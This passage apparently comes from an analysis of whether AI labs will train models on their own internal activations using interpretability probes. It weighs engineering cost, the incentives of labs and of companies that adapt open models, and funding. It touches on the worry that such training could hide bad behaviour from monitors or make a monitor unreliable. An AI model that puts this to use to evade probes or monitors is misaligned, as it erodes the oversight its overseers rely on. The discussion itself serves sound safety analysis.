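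But a lab exercising restraint could still use probes for harmless purposes. Nanda himself would be relaxed about training a model on its internals to write tidier code. None of the work described here reports a released model trained on its internals even for a purpose like this, which suggests labs do not yet expect enough benefit. One commenter doubts restraint would last, and expects labs to use any method that helps until someone proves it hides bad behaviour.

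Access to activations is a modest obstacle. Nanda first wrote that changing a leading lab's highly optimised training software would be "a massive pain". A commenter asked why a lab could not simply add a probe's score to the reward. Nanda conceded that this would be only "fairly annoying", since a lab could read the activations in a second pass over each answer. He still expected labs to resist, because a failed training run is very expensive and every addition brings some risk. Someone who replied to him estimated that the change would take a few days' work at most and carry very little risk. Either way, these are ordinary difficulties of switching methods, and a lab would accept them for a large enough gain. Nanda doubts that a lab would pay even $25 million for such research when it could rediscover the results itself. This sum is 0.5% of what Denain and Wu estimate OpenAI spent on research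 computing in 2024.

There is little sign that past investment in RLHF keeps labs from training on internal signals. Labs can use their existing graders to train probes, and Bhalla and colleagues' method needs preference data. New funding is also available. Goodfire raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop*, and now sells its research platform for $1,000 a month, according to the same podcast's *Thinking in Silico*. Nanda thinks the natural customers for training on internals are companies that adapt open models, which outnumber the leading labs and are less able to do the work themselves. These companies could well adopt it first, but that wouldn't show that RLHF investment holds the leading labs back, because any buyers with simpler software and less to lose if training makes a monitor unreliable would do the same.
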